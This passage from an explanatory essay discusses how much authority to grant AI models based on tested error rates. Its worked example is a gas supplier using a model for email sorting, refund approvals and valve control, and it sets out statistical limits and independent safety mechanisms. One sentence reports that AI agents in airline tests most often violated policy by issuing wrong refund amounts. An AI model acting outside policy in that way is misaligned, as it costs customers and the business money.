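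Samani and Atkeson would let authority change as evidence comes in. One of their methods widens the range of permitted choices after a series of successes and narrows it after failures. This lets a model that turns out better than expected do more, but a short series can mislead. A model that is wrong 5% of the time still has a 36% chance of getting 20 cases in a row right. It is also unsafe to rely on failures as evidence when the harm from them would be unacceptable. Samani and Atkeson want evidence about choices that are off limits for safety reasons to come from offline tests or validated simulations, and they want an independent mechanism to block errors that matter even when rare.

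The last view is that a model should be compared with whatever it replaces. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this for robotic surgery, because surgeons make many mistakes and a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. It would be odd to reject a model that is wrong 1% of the time in favor of a clerk who is wrong 3% of the time. But the comparison may take more evidence than people expect. To reliably tell a 0.5% error rate from a 1% rate, testers would need about 4,700 cases each from the model and what it replaces.

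The choice of comparison also matters. A company might replace a careless clerk with a model when a ten-line program would make fewer mistakes than either. Under the joint guidance, plant owners should consider whether an established technology already meets their needs before using AI. Equal error rates may also not mean equal harm, because one faulty update to a model can give a thousand customers the same wrong answer on the same day, whereas clerks make different mistakes from one another.

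### An inbox, a refund and a valve

A gas supplier might want a model to do three jobs (all figures here are invented). The first is to sort 200 emails a day into folders. At a 2% error rate, the model misfiles four a day, and staff can move them when they notice. The model may be no worse than the person who did the job before, and a sample of a few hundred emails is enough to check this. On all four views, the supplier can let the model work alone.

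That holds only while a mistake does little harm. If a misfiled email reports a smell of gas, sorting the inbox has become part of a safety function, even though the task looks the same. The supplier should give leak reports a separate route, such as an emergency phone line, and use a fixed rule to send a person a copy of any email that mentions gas or a leak. The model should also not be allowed to delete anything.

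For refunds, the supplier can tie the model's authority to the evidence. Suppose it will accept an average loss of 50 cents per refund, and that a wrong refund costs the whole amount. The largest refund that the model may approve is then

limit = $0.50 / upper limit on the error rate

With no errors in 300 checked claims, the upper limit on the error rate is 1% and the model may approve up to $50. If one of those claims was wrong, it may approve up to about $32. After 3,000 checks with no errors, it may approve up to $500. This method requires more reliability when the stakes are higher and gives the model more authority as evidence accumulates. It is also cautious, since the true error rate is probably below the upper limit.

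The checked claims must include enough large ones, because a dishonest customer will put more effort into a story worth $500 than one worth $50. Good results on 3,000 small claims don't justify letting a model decide large ones. Wrong amounts were the agents' most common violation in the airline tests, so the supplier should also have ordinary software check the amounts. Wrong refusals need a separate limit because they cost the customer money and don't appear in the supplier's losses.

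The third job is to close a valve when the pressure in a gas pipe gets too high. Suppose this happens once a year and would kill someone one time in ten if the gas kept flowing. If the supplier tolerates one death in 5,000 years, the valve may fail to close at most once in 500 demands, which is SIL 2. Demonstrating this would take 1,500 representative test demands without a failure. Real demands would take 1,500 years to accumulate, and simulated ones would be representative only to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

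The model may be too slow for the job, however accurate it is. In the IEC's example of a SIL 2 function, a relief valve must open within two seconds of the pressure reaching 2.6 bar, and the commercial models in the humanoid robot tests took four to six seconds per command. The realistic alternative is a pressure switch wired to the valve, which doesn't have to interpret anything, so the agencies' rule is right in this case. Comparing the model with a human is misleading here, because a model that fails one time in 50 looks much better than a person who watches a gauge and fails one time in ten.

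A model's errors can still cause harm when it is limited to giving advice. Suppose the model misses one dangerous rise in pressure in 50, and the operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten. If the operator watches the gauge independently, and either of them can get the valve closed, both fail in only one dangerous rise in 500. If the operator looks at the gauge only when the model raises an alarm, the valve stays open almost 12% of the time, compared with 10% for the operator alone.

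The model could still adjust the ordinary flow of gas, provided the switch and valve are kept separate from it. Its mistakes would still matter because, as the HSE points out, a faulty control system can make its safety system act more often. If the model's adjustments cause dangerous pressure ten times a year instead of once, the same valve, which fails once in 500 demands, will allow a death every 500 years instead of every 5,000. The supplier would have to limit how far the model can change the flow and count how often the switch acts.
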